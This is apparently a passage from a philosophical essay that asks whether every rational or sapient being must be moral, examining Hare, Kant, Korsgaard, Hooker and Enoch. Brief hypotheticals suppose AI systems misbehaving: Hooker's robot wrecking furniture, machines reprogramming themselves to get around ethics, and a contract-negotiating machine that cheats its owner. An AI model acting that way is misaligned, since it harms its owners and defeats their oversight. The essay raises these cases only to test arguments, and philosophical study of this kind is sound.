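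This conclusion is much weaker than it sounds, because a person can endorse a code without following it. The Gerts mention hypocrites, who recommend a code to others while planning to break it themselves, and say that rational people need not always be motivated to follow the system they endorse. The man who shot his partner could endorse a ban on murder, since he has no wish to be shot. He is a moral agent under this definition, whether or not he is morally good.

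The Gerts also suggest that morality is the one "public system" that no rational person can quit. A public system is a set of norms that everyone subject to it can know and can follow without being irrational. Chess is nearly a public system, but its rules stop applying to a player who gets bored and quits. Someone who is bored with morality can break its rules, but he is still liable to blame for doing so unless he ceases to be a moral agent.

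The definition also can't guarantee that there is a code all rational people would endorse. Ethical relativists, such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz, think there isn't one, and that the only moralities are the codes of actual societies and individuals. Whether there is such a code depends largely on what "rational" means. If it means choosing effective means to one's ends, a rational being that cares only about its own survival may well not endorse rules protecting anyone else. The Gerts describe a "hybrid" concept, on which an act is irrational if it increases the agent's own risk of harm without a compensating benefit to her or anyone else. On this concept, it is rational to give a kidney to a stranger, but also to be selfish.

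John Stuart Mill's standard was more demanding. He thought that a mind is in its right state only when that state best promotes the general happiness, and he defined morality as the rules that best secure a happy existence. A mind in its right state would favour those rules. But testing a machine for rationality by this standard would already be testing it for morality, so the two definitions would not be independent.

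We can also define the normative sense without mentioning rational people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "morality" in its normative sense to mean what is actually good or bad, as opposed to what people judge to be so. The link between rationality and morality then no longer holds by definition, so anyone who believes in it has to argue for it.

### Form or content: Hare, MacIntyre and Frankena

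Endorsement is not enough to make a code moral. Societies endorse laws as well as moralities, and all rational people might endorse a code of prudence that included saving for old age. In *Morality, Definition of*, Wong divides the further features philosophers have proposed into formal ones, which concern how a judgement works, and material ones, which concern what it is about.

The philosopher R. M. Hare gave the most influential formal account. He held that moral judgements are universalizable: someone who makes a judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every case like it in the relevant respects. He also held that they are prescriptive, so a person who sincerely says that something ought to happen is telling people to bring it about. LeMasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, goes through Hare's main example. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets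 creditors imprison their debtors. B is inclined to say, "I ought to put A into prison because he will not pay me." By universalizability, anyone in B's position ought to imprison his debtor, so C ought to imprison B. By prescriptivity, B must then accept "Let C put me into prison". B is unwilling to do so, so he has to give up his judgement about A.

The argument does not depend on B's being afraid of C. C need not even exist, because B only has to imagine the case with the roles reversed. Hare acknowledged that B can escape the argument by declining to make any moral judgement about the matter. B can also escape it by being what Hare called a "fanatic", who believes so strongly in imprisoning debtors that he sincerely accepts going to prison himself. Hare said that universalizability is a matter of logic and that no substantive moral principle follows from it alone.

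Another formal feature is overridingness, which philosophers understand in two ways. Hare's work suggests that a person's morality is whatever code she treats as most important. Others hold that nobody should break a moral requirement for non-moral reasons. The Gerts point out that this is trivially true if "should" means "morally should", so those who hold it usually mean "rationally should". Henry Sidgwick wanted to show that reason requires us to choose morality over self-interest, but he despaired of doing so.

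In 1957 Alasdair MacIntyre argued against the claim that all moral judgements are universalizable. He used Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young Frenchman in the Second World War who had to choose between joining de Gaulle's forces and staying with his mother to care for her. He might choose one course while allowing that someone else in his situation could choose the other. MacIntyre also imagined a pacifist who says that he ought to take no part in war but that he cannot condemn responsible people who fight. This looks like a moral judgement, and the pacifist may have moral grounds for refusing to prescribe to others. MacIntyre concluded that universalizability belongs to the morality of liberals, who want the same standard to apply to everyone, and that they had built their own morality into the meaning of "moral".

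According to LeMasters, Don Locke, another critic of Hare, thought MacIntyre's use of Sartre's student missed the point, because the student can judge it wrong for another man to stay at home without blaming him for it. Locke's own objection was that universalizability is trivial. Someone may cite any general difference between two cases as a reason for judging them differently, so the principle seems to amount to the claim that cases are alike unless they are different.

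The American moral philosopher William Frankena replied the following year in *MacIntyre On Defining Morality* (1958), arguing that one of MacIntyre's arguments adapted G. E. Moore's argument against defining "good". Moore had said that if someone defines "good" as, say, "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether pleasant things are good, so the definition must be wrong. Frankena, who wanted to keep looking for a definition of "moral", pointed out that if MacIntyre's version worked, it would rule out every such definition, including any that MacIntyre might prefer.

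Frankena was also uneasy with definitions by content. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had proposed that the function of ethics is to reconcile people's aims and wishes, so an argument that ignores the harmony of society is not a moral argument. Critics replied that Nietzsche rejected this aim but was still offering a rival morality. In a later paper, which McCarney quotes, Frankena generalised the point. He wrote that anyone who makes some feature essential to morality "will have his Nietzsche", and must either give up the definition or deny that this opponent has a moral view. McCarney finds this too pessimistic. He accepts that we can't show every rival definition to be incoherent, but thinks we can find much better reasons for one than for the others. He ends up tying moral assessment to human good and harm.

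The claim that "no true morality ignores human welfare" resembles Flew's "no true Scotsman". It may be a discovery about morality or a way to avoid arguing with Nietzsche. It at least makes clear what it excludes, and a defender of the thesis who adopts it has more to prove, because he must show that every sapient being's code is concerned with welfare.

### Etiquette, a gang and a being that preserves buildings

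Three codes show how these definitions differ. The first is etiquette, such as the rule against picking one's teeth in company. The second is the code of a criminal gang, whose members must never inform on one another and must hurt anyone who does. The third belongs to an imaginary being that thinks everyone ought to preserve old buildings, whatever happens to the people in them. This being is perfectly consistent, and would let a falling beam crush it if moving the beam would damage a wall.

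In Frankena's wording, reported in *Morality and Self-Government* (1981), the condition on content is that a moral code judges actions by their effect on "the feelings, interests, ideals, etc., of other persons" or other sentient beings. The table applies this condition, the two formal features and the Gerts' normative sense to each code.

| | Universalizable | Treated as overriding | Judges acts by their effects on others | All rational people would endorse it |
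|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etiquette | Yes | Rarely | Slightly | No |
| Gang's code | Only if it also applies to rival gangs | Yes | Yes, but may count only members | Unlikely |
| Preserving buildings | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on what "rational" includes |

Hare holds that every judgement with descriptive meaning is universalizable, even "this is red". Judgements of etiquette are therefore universalizable too, so this feature cannot separate morals from manners. Overridingness distinguishes them better, since most hosts would ignore table manners if a guest were choking. But if someone put table manners above everything else, table manners would be his morality by this standard. The normative sense excludes etiquette altogether. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* observed that there are no plausible conditions under which all rational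 beings would accept one "correct" set of manners.

A gang member who says "protect our gang" is appealing to a particular group, which Hare rules out because he allows only general properties to be morally relevant. The member can repair his code by saying that everyone ought to be loyal to their own gang. He must then accept that a rival ought to hurt him if the rival's loyalties require it, and some gangsters might accept that. The condition on content also runs into difficulty here, because it must specify whose interests count. Requiring concern for only some other people would make the gang's code a moral one, while requiring concern for everyone would mean that many societies have never had a moral code.

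Defining morality by cooperation doesn't remove the difficulty. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry regards morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation and conflict, and points to rules about kinship and exchange that appear in nearly all societies. But a gang's code solves such problems for its members, often by harming other people. The Gerts doubt whether Curry's account can distinguish morality from law, which also reduces conflict.

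The being that preserves buildings is the most important case for the thesis. It has the same structure as Hare's fanatic, and by the formal definitions it has a moral code. A defender who uses those definitions can count it as support for the thesis, but that does not show that people would be safe with it. If he requires concern for others instead, the being has no moral code and is a counterexample, if such a being is possible. He cannot use a formal definition to show that all sapient beings are moral and then use the definition that requires concern for others to explain why we would be safe with them.

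### Moral Twin Earth

If the being calls preserving buildings "good", it could be disagreeing with us about what is good, or using our word for something else, as an Englishman and an American use "football" for different games. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment in the early 1990s that bears on this question.

They adapted an example from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet called Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the lakes and taps is a chemical other than H₂O. Its inhabitants call that chemical "water". If one of them says "water is not H₂O", she is not contradicting an Earth chemist who says it is, because they are talking about different liquids.

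Horgan and Timmons argued against naturalist moral realism, the view that moral facts exist and are a kind of natural fact. A naturalist has to explain how a word like "right" comes to refer to one natural property and not another. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example of an explanation on which "right" refers to whichever property of actions causally regulates our practices of praise and blame. If people on Earth tend to praise acts because those acts maximise happiness, "right" refers to maximising happiness.

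Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth whose people are very like us, except that a different property regulates their praise. Suppose that property is conformity to certain duties, such as never killing an innocent person. By the naturalist's explanation, their word "right" refers to that property. An Earth visitor says that it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and her host says that it is not. If their words refer to different properties, both can be speaking the truth, just as both chemists can. Yet they seem to be disagreeing, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that the naturalist's explanation is wrong.

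According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think this objection is fatal to any form of naturalism it applies to. Others defend naturalism by replying that the story leaves out too much, and that our sense that there is a disagreement fades once someone fills in the details. Naturalists could also reply that people can disagree about what to do even when their moral words refer to different properties. Jorn Sonderholm argued that our intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend their argument against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

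The outcome affects what the thesis could mean for minds very different from ours. Suppose that a being's "good" refers to whatever regulates its own praise. A machine that praised and practised deception would then be "good" in its own language, as would almost any being that lived up to its own standards. The claim that all sapient beings do what they call "good" might be true, but we could not infer from it that they do what we call good. If the machine instead disagrees with us about what is good, at least one side is mistaken. Sapient beings can then make mistaken moral judgements, so making moral judgements does not ensure being morally good.

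The thought experiment is less helpful for understanding the being that preserves buildings. The people of Moral Twin Earth blame one another, feel guilty and argue about what to do much as we do, so it is natural to translate their word as "right". A being that felt no guilt and never argued might use the sound "good" only to label well-preserved walls, which would make it more like Brandom's parrot than like someone who disagrees with us about morality.

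### Elephants, moral subjects and moral agents

All these definitions concern codes and judgements, and an elephant presumably has neither. But Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, argues that an elephant could be moral in a sense not covered by the usual division into moral agents and moral patients. He begins with Eleanor, a dying elephant matriarch who can no longer stand. Grace, an elephant from another family, helps her up and gently pushes her to get her to walk. When Eleanor falls again, Grace shrieks, tries and fails to lift her, and stays beside her for an hour as night comes on.

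Rowlands separates acting for moral reasons from being responsible, the two parts of moral agency. He defines a moral subject as a being that is at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations, and he holds that such a being need not be responsible for anything. In the IAI interview *Animal Morality*, he recalls that medieval courts tried and executed animals, and says that most people now find this silly. He agrees that animals are not responsible, but thinks that some are moral subjects.

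Rowlands holds that the considerations that move animals are emotions with moral content. He gives the example of a man called Smith, who is indignant because Jones snubbed him. Smith's indignation would be misplaced if Jones had not snubbed him, or if she was entitled to because he had behaved insufferably. So it is appropriate only if the moral claim that Jones was wrong to snub him is true. Rowlands calls an emotion morally laden if it is appropriate, in this sense, only when some moral claim is true. The one who feels the emotion need not be able to think of the claim. Grace's compassion could be morally laden even if she has no concept of badness, because it is appropriate only if Eleanor's suffering is bad.

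Rowlands argues only that this is possible. People who study elephants would have to determine what actually moved Grace. The emotions he counts as morally laden also include malice and resentment, so a moral subject need not be kind. A moral subject also needs to act on moral considerations only sometimes, so a murderer who once comforted a friend out of compassion qualifies. The claim that all sapient beings are moral subjects therefore has content, but it implies very little about how they will behave.

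Followers of Kant object that Grace's emotions are not moral motives. Christine Korsgaard, whom Rowlands quotes, says that an animal acting on instinct is aware of what it fears or wants, while a rational animal is also aware that it fears or wants it, and can ask whether it should act on the feeling. Rowlands reconstructs the argument for requiring this ability. A creature that cannot examine its motives cannot control them, so it makes no sense to say that it ought to resist them, because "ought" implies "can". And a motive that one could never be obliged to resist or embrace is not a moral motive.

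Rowlands replies that someone can be motivated to do something without being open to praise or blame for it. Suppose his wife has hypnotised him so that he longs to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". He deserves no credit for the clean floor, but he did want to mop it. He also doubts that reflection provides the control Kantians want. If Grace is at the mercy of her feelings, a creature that reflects may be just as much at the mercy of its reflections, and it would need further reflection to control those.

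Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, thinks this defence proves too much. Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for an action if it expresses good or ill will towards others, even if they acted from habit or without deliberating. If Grace acts from real concern for Eleanor, she seems to meet the same standard. Rowlands could insist that responsibility requires reflection, but he would then need to explain why moral motivation does not. Delon concludes that animals are either less moral or more responsible than many of their defenders say.

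He doesn't want to attribute responsibility to animals lightly. Farmers already regard wolves and coyotes as a nuisance, and people might treat these animals worse if they thought them wicked. But if animals are responsible for some of what they do, then a being can be a moral agent without being sapient in Brandom's sense, and we would need to revise the common view that only beings who can reason are moral agents.

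## Whether being a rational agent already includes morality

Philosophers who follow Kant defend a version of the thesis that would be both necessary and informative. They take being sapient to mean being answerable to reasons, and argue that any such being is subject to the moral law, whether or not it cares about morality. If they are right, this also applies to sapient artificial beings, because the argument does not depend on human biology or upbringing. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Kant wanted a proof that would hold for every rational being with a will, not only for humans.

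### Kant on freedom and the moral law

The argument starts from the will, which Kant treats as a kind of cause. A billiard ball moves because something else pushes it. A will is free if it can take effect without anything outside pushing it. Kant holds that every cause operates according to a law, so a free will must have a law too. That law cannot come from outside, because the will would then be pushed like the billiard ball. The will must therefore give itself its law, and Kant calls this autonomy.

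A maxim is the principle behind someone's action, such as "when I need money, I will promise to repay a loan even though I know I can't". According to Kant, a will that is a law to itself acts only on maxims that could also be universal laws. This is the categorical imperative, his principle of morality, so he concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are identical". A will can presumably be under a law without obeying it, as a speeding driver is still subject to the speed limit. On this reading, the conclusion is about moral agency and does not imply that free beings are morally good.

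Kant says that we reach this conclusion just by analysing the concept of freedom, which makes it sound true by definition, like "all bachelors are unmarried". But in the same passage (4:447 in the standard numbering) he calls the principle of morality synthetic, because analysing the idea of an absolutely good will can't show that its maxims can always be universal laws. Something else has to connect the two, and he thinks the concept of freedom leads us to it.

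We know from the meaning of "owe" that anyone who owes money has a creditor, but analyzing the word won't show that I owe anybody anything. Similarly, analysis might show that a free will is under the moral law, but not that you or I or a machine has a free will. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good* describes Kant's aim in much the same way. He wants to prove that we are in fact free and rational beings, and therefore that the imperative really does obligate us.

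Kant ascribes freedom to every rational being because such a being has to regard itself as the author of its own judgements. A juror who learns that a drug in her coffee settled her verdict can no longer think that she reached it from the evidence. Kant thinks a rational being must also regard itself as the author of its decisions about what to do, so it can act only "under the idea of freedom". He does not try to prove at this point that such a being is free. He argues that it makes no practical difference, because the laws that would hold for a free being also hold for one that must take itself to be free in order to act.

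### The circle and Kant's way out

At 4:450 Kant raises the suspicion that he has been arguing in a circle. We assume that we are free so that we can think of ourselves as subject to moral laws, and then think we are subject to them because we assumed that we are free. Freedom and giving oneself laws are both autonomy, so neither can support the other. Kant compares them to different fractions with the same value.

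To escape, Kant looks for evidence of freedom outside morality and finds it in thinking. The senses show us things only as they affect us, and we know even ourselves this way when we look inward. But reason produces ideas that go far beyond what the senses supply. He concludes that a rational being has to consider itself from two standpoints. As part of the "sensible world", its behavior is determined by its desires and the laws of nature. As a thinking being, it belongs to an "intelligible world" and must take itself to be independent of those causes.

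The two standpoints also explain why morality takes the form of an "ought". If I belonged only to the intelligible world, I would always act as the moral law requires. Because I also belong to the sensible world, I have desires that conflict with the law, so it is something I ought to follow but might not. To confirm this, Kant gives the example of a malicious villain who is used to reasoning, and who is therefore rational without being morally good. When this man sees examples of honesty and kindness, he wishes he had these qualities too, but his impulses prevent him from acquiring them.

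Few scholars think Kant's argument succeeds. Saunders (2021), in *Some hope for Kant's Groundwork III*, collects their verdicts, which include "shipwreck" and one of philosophy's "most spectacular train wrecks". He reduces the argument to two premises: a rational will is a free will, and a free will stands under the moral law. Critics object that Kant has not shown that we have rational wills. Saunders agrees with the Kant scholar Henry Allison that the problem Kant noticed in his own reasoning was this unproved assumption, not strictly a circle.

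Critics also object that "free" means different things in the two premises. The juror has to suppose that nothing is interfering with her judgement, but it does not follow that she can set aside all her desires when she acts, which is the kind of freedom the moral law seems to require.

Saunders believes that Kant can answer both complaints, but he thinks the argument only entitles people who already take themselves to be under the moral law to go on doing so. In his view, it does not prove the law's authority to someone who rejects it. That may be enough to reassure a conscientious person, but it is less useful for deciding about a machine, which may not take itself to be under the moral law.

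Kant changed his approach within three years. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he called the moral law "a fact of pure reason" and said, in a passage quoted in *About the Groundwork*, that no deduction can prove its reality. He now argued from the moral law to freedom, holding that when we recognise that we ought to do something, this reveals that we are free to do it. Someone who starts from the moral law cannot also use freedom to prove that every rational being is under it.

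The *Groundwork* argument has another gap, at the step that supplies the moral content. A will that gives itself a law needs some law or other, but Kant concludes that it needs one that could hold for everybody. The ruthless strategist, who ruins his rivals for profit, might give himself the law "always do what makes me richest" and follow it without exception. A Kantian has to explain why a will needs more than a law like this.

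### Korsgaard's argument from self-constitution

Christine Korsgaard has tried to close this gap without relying on an intelligible world. Her position is a form of constitutivism, the view that the norms binding an agent follow from what it is to be an agent at all. Constitutivists often compare action to chess. Trying to checkmate the opponent is part of what it is to play chess, and this aim makes some moves better than others. Constitutivists think that action has an aim or standard of this kind.

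Korsgaard developed her argument mainly in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009). It goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings have to act. Someone who resolves to do nothing has chosen to do nothing, and that is an action too.
2. A movement is a person's action only if it comes from her as a whole. A twitch comes from some force at work in her.
3. Nobody is a whole automatically, because everyone has conflicting desires. A person makes herself a whole by choosing according to principles that she accepts as her own, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution.
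4. A principle can unify a person only if it is general, so that it also applies to other occasions like the present one.
5. The reasons that her principles give her must be reasons for everyone, so she must be able to will those principles as laws for all rational beings.
6. The moral law requires people to act on principles that they can will as laws for all rational beings. So anyone who acts is committed to the moral law.

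Korsgaard describes a student, Jeremy, whose life lacks the kind of principle she has in mind. He sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop attracts him, but before he finds it a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home, but his head hurts too much to study. Each decision made sense at the time, but he ends the evening with no studying done, hardly any walk, no book and no beer. If someone always gave way to the latest desire, there would be only a succession of desires and nobody who acted on them.

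The fifth step contains the moral content. The first four could be true of the strategist, whose principle is general and has held his life together for decades. He resists distractions much better than Jeremy does. Korsgaard herself acknowledged in 1996 that willing a law is not yet willing the moral law, because a law might cover every occasion in one person's life without covering every rational being.

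Korsgaard supports the fifth step by arguing that reasons are public. If I decide today to see a dentist next week, my decision achieves nothing unless I still treat today's reasons as reasons next week. So even a single life requires reasons that a person's selves at different times can share, and she thinks sharing reasons with other people is no different in kind. If a student can't meet a teacher at a proposed hour because of another class, the class is a reason for both of them to choose a different hour.

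The strategist can reply that he has to take his future self's reasons seriously because he needs that self to carry out his plans, but he only needs his rivals to be predictable. He understands why a rival wants to stay solvent and uses this in his planning, but he does not regard it as a reason to leave the rival alone. Unless Korsgaard can show that he is mistaken about reasons, someone who doubts the thesis can accept her first four steps and reject the fifth.

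Other constitutivists claim less. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (Paakkunainen 2018) explains that only the most ambitious of them derive moral norms from agency. J. David Velleman holds that every action aims at self-understanding, so people do better as agents when their actions make sense to them. A burglar who knows why he burgles could do well by this standard. For James Dreier, agents are disposed to take what they recognise as the means to their desired ends, which the strategist does better than most of us. Michael Smith also starts from the satisfaction of desires, but adds that a perfectly functioning agent has further desires that incline her to act morally. Because the moral content comes from these further desires, he has to show that every ideal agent would have them.

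### Hooker's autonomous machines

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, applies Kantian reasoning to machines. He defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both physically, by reference to a brain or a circuit, and by reasons that we can sensibly attribute to whoever acted. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only physical explanations, but if someone holds his breath to stop the hiccups, his behaviour has both kinds. His reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain what he did.

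A machine can meet this definition even if its owner understands its program completely. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When he asks why, it says its joints are rusting and its mechanic advised it to stay away from water until it can get a rustproof coating. If he can routinely talk to the robot like this, he can rationally regard it as an agent, even if it has no emotions or other human traits.

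Hooker's main example of wrongdoing is a convenient lie. Suppose I lie to someone just because it is convenient. The validity of reasons does not depend on who has them, so if convenience justifies my lie, it justifies anyone's. Hooker infers that in choosing to lie, I adopt the policy that everyone should lie whenever it is convenient. But if everyone did this, nobody would believe the lies, and mine would fail. So I both adopt the policy and, because it would defeat my purpose, do not adopt it. My reasons are contradictory and cannot explain what I did, so the lie was not an action. Hooker thinks similar arguments cover other kinds of wrongdoing, and concludes that all actions are ethical. A truly autonomous machine, whose behaviour consists of actions, is therefore ethical.

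Hooker argues for this conclusion rather than building it into his definition of action, which refers to explanation and coherence but not to morality. The argument seems to fail when he moves from "my reason would justify anyone" to "I am adopting a policy for everyone". A fraudster can admit that convenience is as good a reason for other people to lie as it is for him, while correctly believing that most people are honest and relying on it. His beliefs and aims are consistent with one another and conflict only with the supposition that everyone lies as he does, which he knows to be false. They also explain his behaviour well enough for a detective to predict his next lie.

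The test's result depends heavily on the lie's purpose. Hooker says the test permits a lie to protect a refugee, because the purpose is to keep information from the authorities. If everyone lied in such cases, the authorities would probably stop believing people, but they still would not find the refugee. The test also seems to permit some wrongs for the same reason. The blackmailer who threatened to post a woman's letters could succeed even if everyone with such letters did the same, since such a threat does not depend on blackmail being rare.

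Hooker could exclude blackmail with a second principle, which forbids anyone to choose a plan that she must rationally believe to be inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan. He argues that if I violate your autonomy for some reason, you could have the same reason to violate mine, so I would be endorsing the violation of my own autonomy and thus deciding not to do what I have decided to do. But two bidders at an auction can each admit that the other has an equally good reason to outbid her without deciding to lose. The blackmailer can likewise admit that someone who held his letters would have a reason to blackmail him, while still intending to prevent it.

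### The furniture is still broken

Even if Hooker's argument worked, it would offer less protection than the title of his paper suggests. He imagines that his robot destroys the furniture whenever he is out of town, and does nothing else. Because this behaviour is unethical, he argues, it is not an exercise of agency, so he can lock the robot in a closet during his holiday without violating its autonomy. If another robot wrecked the living room between mopping the kitchen and cleaning the toilet, he would have to interfere as little as possible, for example by installing a fix that stops it whenever it starts destroying the furniture.

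These may be good rules for owners, but in both cases the robot has destroyed the furniture. "All actions are ethical" remains true only because the destruction does not count as an action. Mosquitoes are not agents on this account either, but they still kill many people.

Hooker also predicts that autonomous machines will not oppress humans, because that would violate autonomy, and that a machine with the right ethical knowledge will not reprogram itself to get around ethics, because that would be unethical. Given his definitions, nothing could count against these predictions, since a machine that did either would not be acting autonomously then. They don't help a woman decide whether to switch on a particular machine. She could talk to it about rust and dishes for a year, find all its reasons coherent, and still not know whether it will one day do something Hooker would classify as mere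 behaviour.

He compares building autonomous machines to raising children, warns that some will turn out to be "clever scoundrels", and recommends safeguards. But if his theory is right, it is hard to see how there could be clever scoundrels. A clever scoundrel finds effective reasons for each step of a fraud, while the theory implies that the fraud has no coherent reasons behind it.

### Whom to blame for bad actions

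If wrongdoing is not action, it is unclear whom we can blame for it. Suppose an embezzler forges invoices for three years and keeps a second set of books to hide the theft. We blame him because he did these things. If the forgeries were not his actions, strictly speaking nobody embezzled anything. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, mentions this as a worry about constitutivism in general. If an agent has to meet the standards of agency to exist, there may be only perfect agents and nobody left to criticise.

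Kant has a version of the same problem. If a will is free only when it follows its own law, and a thief follows his desires, then the thief is not free and we cannot blame him. Henry Sidgwick made this objection in 1888, arguing that Kant used "freedom" both for acting rationally and for the power to choose between right and wrong. Kant made clear in his 1793 book on religion that he thought wrongdoers freely choose the maxims they act on, which requires the second kind of freedom.

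Hooker accepts that his theory leaves no room for blame, and thinks ethics is better off without it. He would judge behaviour right or wrong without asking who is responsible, because physical and social causes determine what every agent does. He thinks that people who feel a need to hold someone responsible really need a way to encourage ethical behaviour. The law might therefore make designers liable for the harm their machines do, even if the designers took every available precaution. This could be a sensible policy, but the machines in Hooker's conclusion would act ethically without being answerable for what they do, and being answerable is half of what makes a being a moral agent.

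Korsgaard replies that actions can be defective. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, because houses are for shelter, but it is still a house. Similarly, she thinks a wrong action does badly what actions are for, which is making the agent the unified author of what she does. As Paakkunainen describes the view, agents are disposed to follow the categorical imperative and the principle of taking the means to one's ends, and to exercise agency is to manifest these dispositions at least to some degree, so an action can fall short of the standard and still be an action.

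For Korsgaard, wrongdoing is like a bad chess move, such as leaving the queen undefended, while for Hooker it is like sliding a rook along a diagonal, which is not a chess move at all.

| | What makes a being a rational agent | How morality follows | What the embezzler's fraud is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | It can act only under the idea of freedom | It is under the moral law | A wrong act, freely chosen according to his later work |
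| Korsgaard | It unifies itself by acting on principles | It is under the moral law, and is a better agent if it obeys | A defective action |
| Hooker | It can act for coherent reasons | All its actions are ethical | Not an action |

Korsgaard's reply lets us blame the embezzler, but it weakens her argument's support for the thesis. If his fraud is a defective action, he is a rational agent who is not morally good. All rational agents would then be moral only in the sense that a moral standard applies to them.

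Korsgaard also has to show that something is wrong with the embezzler's agency. Jeremy's defect is easy to see without a moral judgement, because he finishes nothing he starts, but the embezzler kept two sets of books for three years. Following Plato, Korsgaard describes several kinds of badly governed soul, including a tyrannical one ruled by a single obsession. But the embezzler may have thought calmly about his greed and approved of it. If his embezzling is the only sign that he is disunified, we have not found a defect in his agency that is distinct from his dishonesty.

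### Enoch's shmagent

Even if Korsgaard is right that immoral people are defective agents, they might still ask why they should care. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a sceptic who accepts that nobody can be an agent without aiming at self-constitution, and replies that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very similar to an agent but lacks that aim, and performs "shmactions" instead of actions.

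The objection compares agency to chess. The rules and aim of chess determine which move is best, but they give a player a reason to make it only if she has a reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, she should get out, whatever the best move is. Enoch thinks the standards of agency work the same way. They give us reasons to act only if we have a reason to be agents, and that reason would have to come from outside agency. If he is right, agency cannot be the ultimate source of the norms that apply to us.

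Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, everything else we do is an exercise of agency, including playing chess, quitting it or taking up gardening instead. Second, a chess player can step outside the game to consider whether to go on playing, but nobody can step outside agency to consider whether to be an agent, because weighing reasons is itself an exercise of agency. Even someone contemplating suicide is looking for a good enough reason. So a sceptic who argues with us about agency is already an agent. A being truly indifferent to the standards of agency could exist, but if it produced the sceptic's words, it would be reciting them like a parrot.

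Enoch also suggested that someone who cannot stop being an agent might take part half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero compares this to playing chess at gunpoint. The player may make all the right moves, but he is trying to stay alive, not to win, so he is only pretending to play. But nobody can merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is intentional and so is a real exercise of agency.

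Enoch returned to the argument in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010). Paakkunainen recounts his example of a philosopher who argues in a philosophy paper that nobody should write philosophy papers. Doing this is in some way incoherent, but if her argument is sound, the rest of us should still stop writing them. Similarly, it may not matter whether a shmagent can coherently ask for a reason to be an agent, if the request is fair. The fact that we cannot stop being agents doesn't obviously answer the request either. Paakkunainen imagines a game of stealing food from children. If I couldn't stop playing it, that would not seem to give me a reason to steal the food.

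*The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) also defends constitutivism, but without claiming that agency is inescapable. People escape it whenever they fall asleep. They must act as agents to stop being agents deliberately, but that doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to stand up in an office before leaving it doesn't make the office inescapable.

Silverstein separates two questions. The first is whether an agent should go on being one, which a soldier faces when he considers jumping on a grenade to save his comrades. This question makes sense, and the standards of agency can answer it. They keep their authority even if the answer is that he should jump. The second is whether a being that is not an agent has a reason to become one. Silverstein thinks that this question makes no sense, because only beings that can act for reasons have reasons to act. A sleeper, for example, cannot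 wake up for a reason. Enoch might say that shmagents have reasons for shmaction, but we could just as easily say that rocks perform "ractions", and this would not show that rocks have reasons to perform them.

Silverstein's defence requires a close connection between having reasons and being able to reason, a connection Enoch seems to reject. Someone might think, for example, that a squirrel has a reason to keep off the road even though it cannot think about the matter. *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) raises a different problem for constitutivists. The standard reply to Enoch is that an agent would defeat itself by becoming a shmagent. Leffler agrees, but points out that this reply doesn't address shmagents who are already outside agency and are considering whether to be agents.

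Paakkunainen thinks that much of this debate has been about the wrong question. She thinks a shmagent could be interested in philosophy and ask what reason there is to be an agent, but that constitutivists do not need to give it one. The way a ball's surface reflects light can explain why the ball is red without itself being red. Similarly, facts about agency could explain why we have certain reasons without there being a further reason to be an agent. Constitutivists still have to explain why the standards of agency give us reasons when the standards of chess do not, but they had to explain that before Enoch raised his objection.

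Her reply seems to me to prevent a quick refutation, but it does not supply the missing explanation. It also does not address how much morality anyone can derive from agency. Enoch granted his opponents their derivations for the sake of argument. Ferrero and Silverstein both acknowledge a separate objection, that the nature of agency is too thin to yield substantive norms, but neither tries to answer it in his reply to Enoch.

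### What a constitutivist would have to prove

Which beings the argument covers depends heavily on how much agency requires. Ferrero thinks that a being indifferent to the standards of agency could behave like an agent for long only in extraordinary circumstances. Silverstein compares the idea of such a being to "shmess", a game just like chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. Whether they are right depends on what those standards are.

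If being an agent only requires taking effective means to one's ends, they are probably right, since a being without this ability could not plan a robbery or a picnic. But this standard isn't moral, and the strategist meets it easily. If being an agent requires willing one's principles as laws for all rational beings, the standard has moral content, but a being might then plan very well without being an agent. For example, a machine could negotiate contracts and cheat its owner without ever considering whether everyone could act as it does. A constitutivist could call this machine a shmagent rather than an agent, and it might then pose no challenge to her theory, but its owner would still have lost her money.

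A constitutivist therefore has to use the same standard of agency throughout. She has to say how we can recognise an agent by signs that do not depend on its morals, such as making plans, keeping to decisions and revising its claims when someone gives it a good reason. She then has to show that any being with these abilities is committed to treating other people's reasons as reasons for itself. This is Korsgaard's fifth step, and defining a reason as something that counts for everyone is not enough to establish it. By that definition the strategist has no reasons for what he does, but he can say that he has "schmeasons" and carry on. The constitutivist has to show that he is making a mistake by standards he already accepts.

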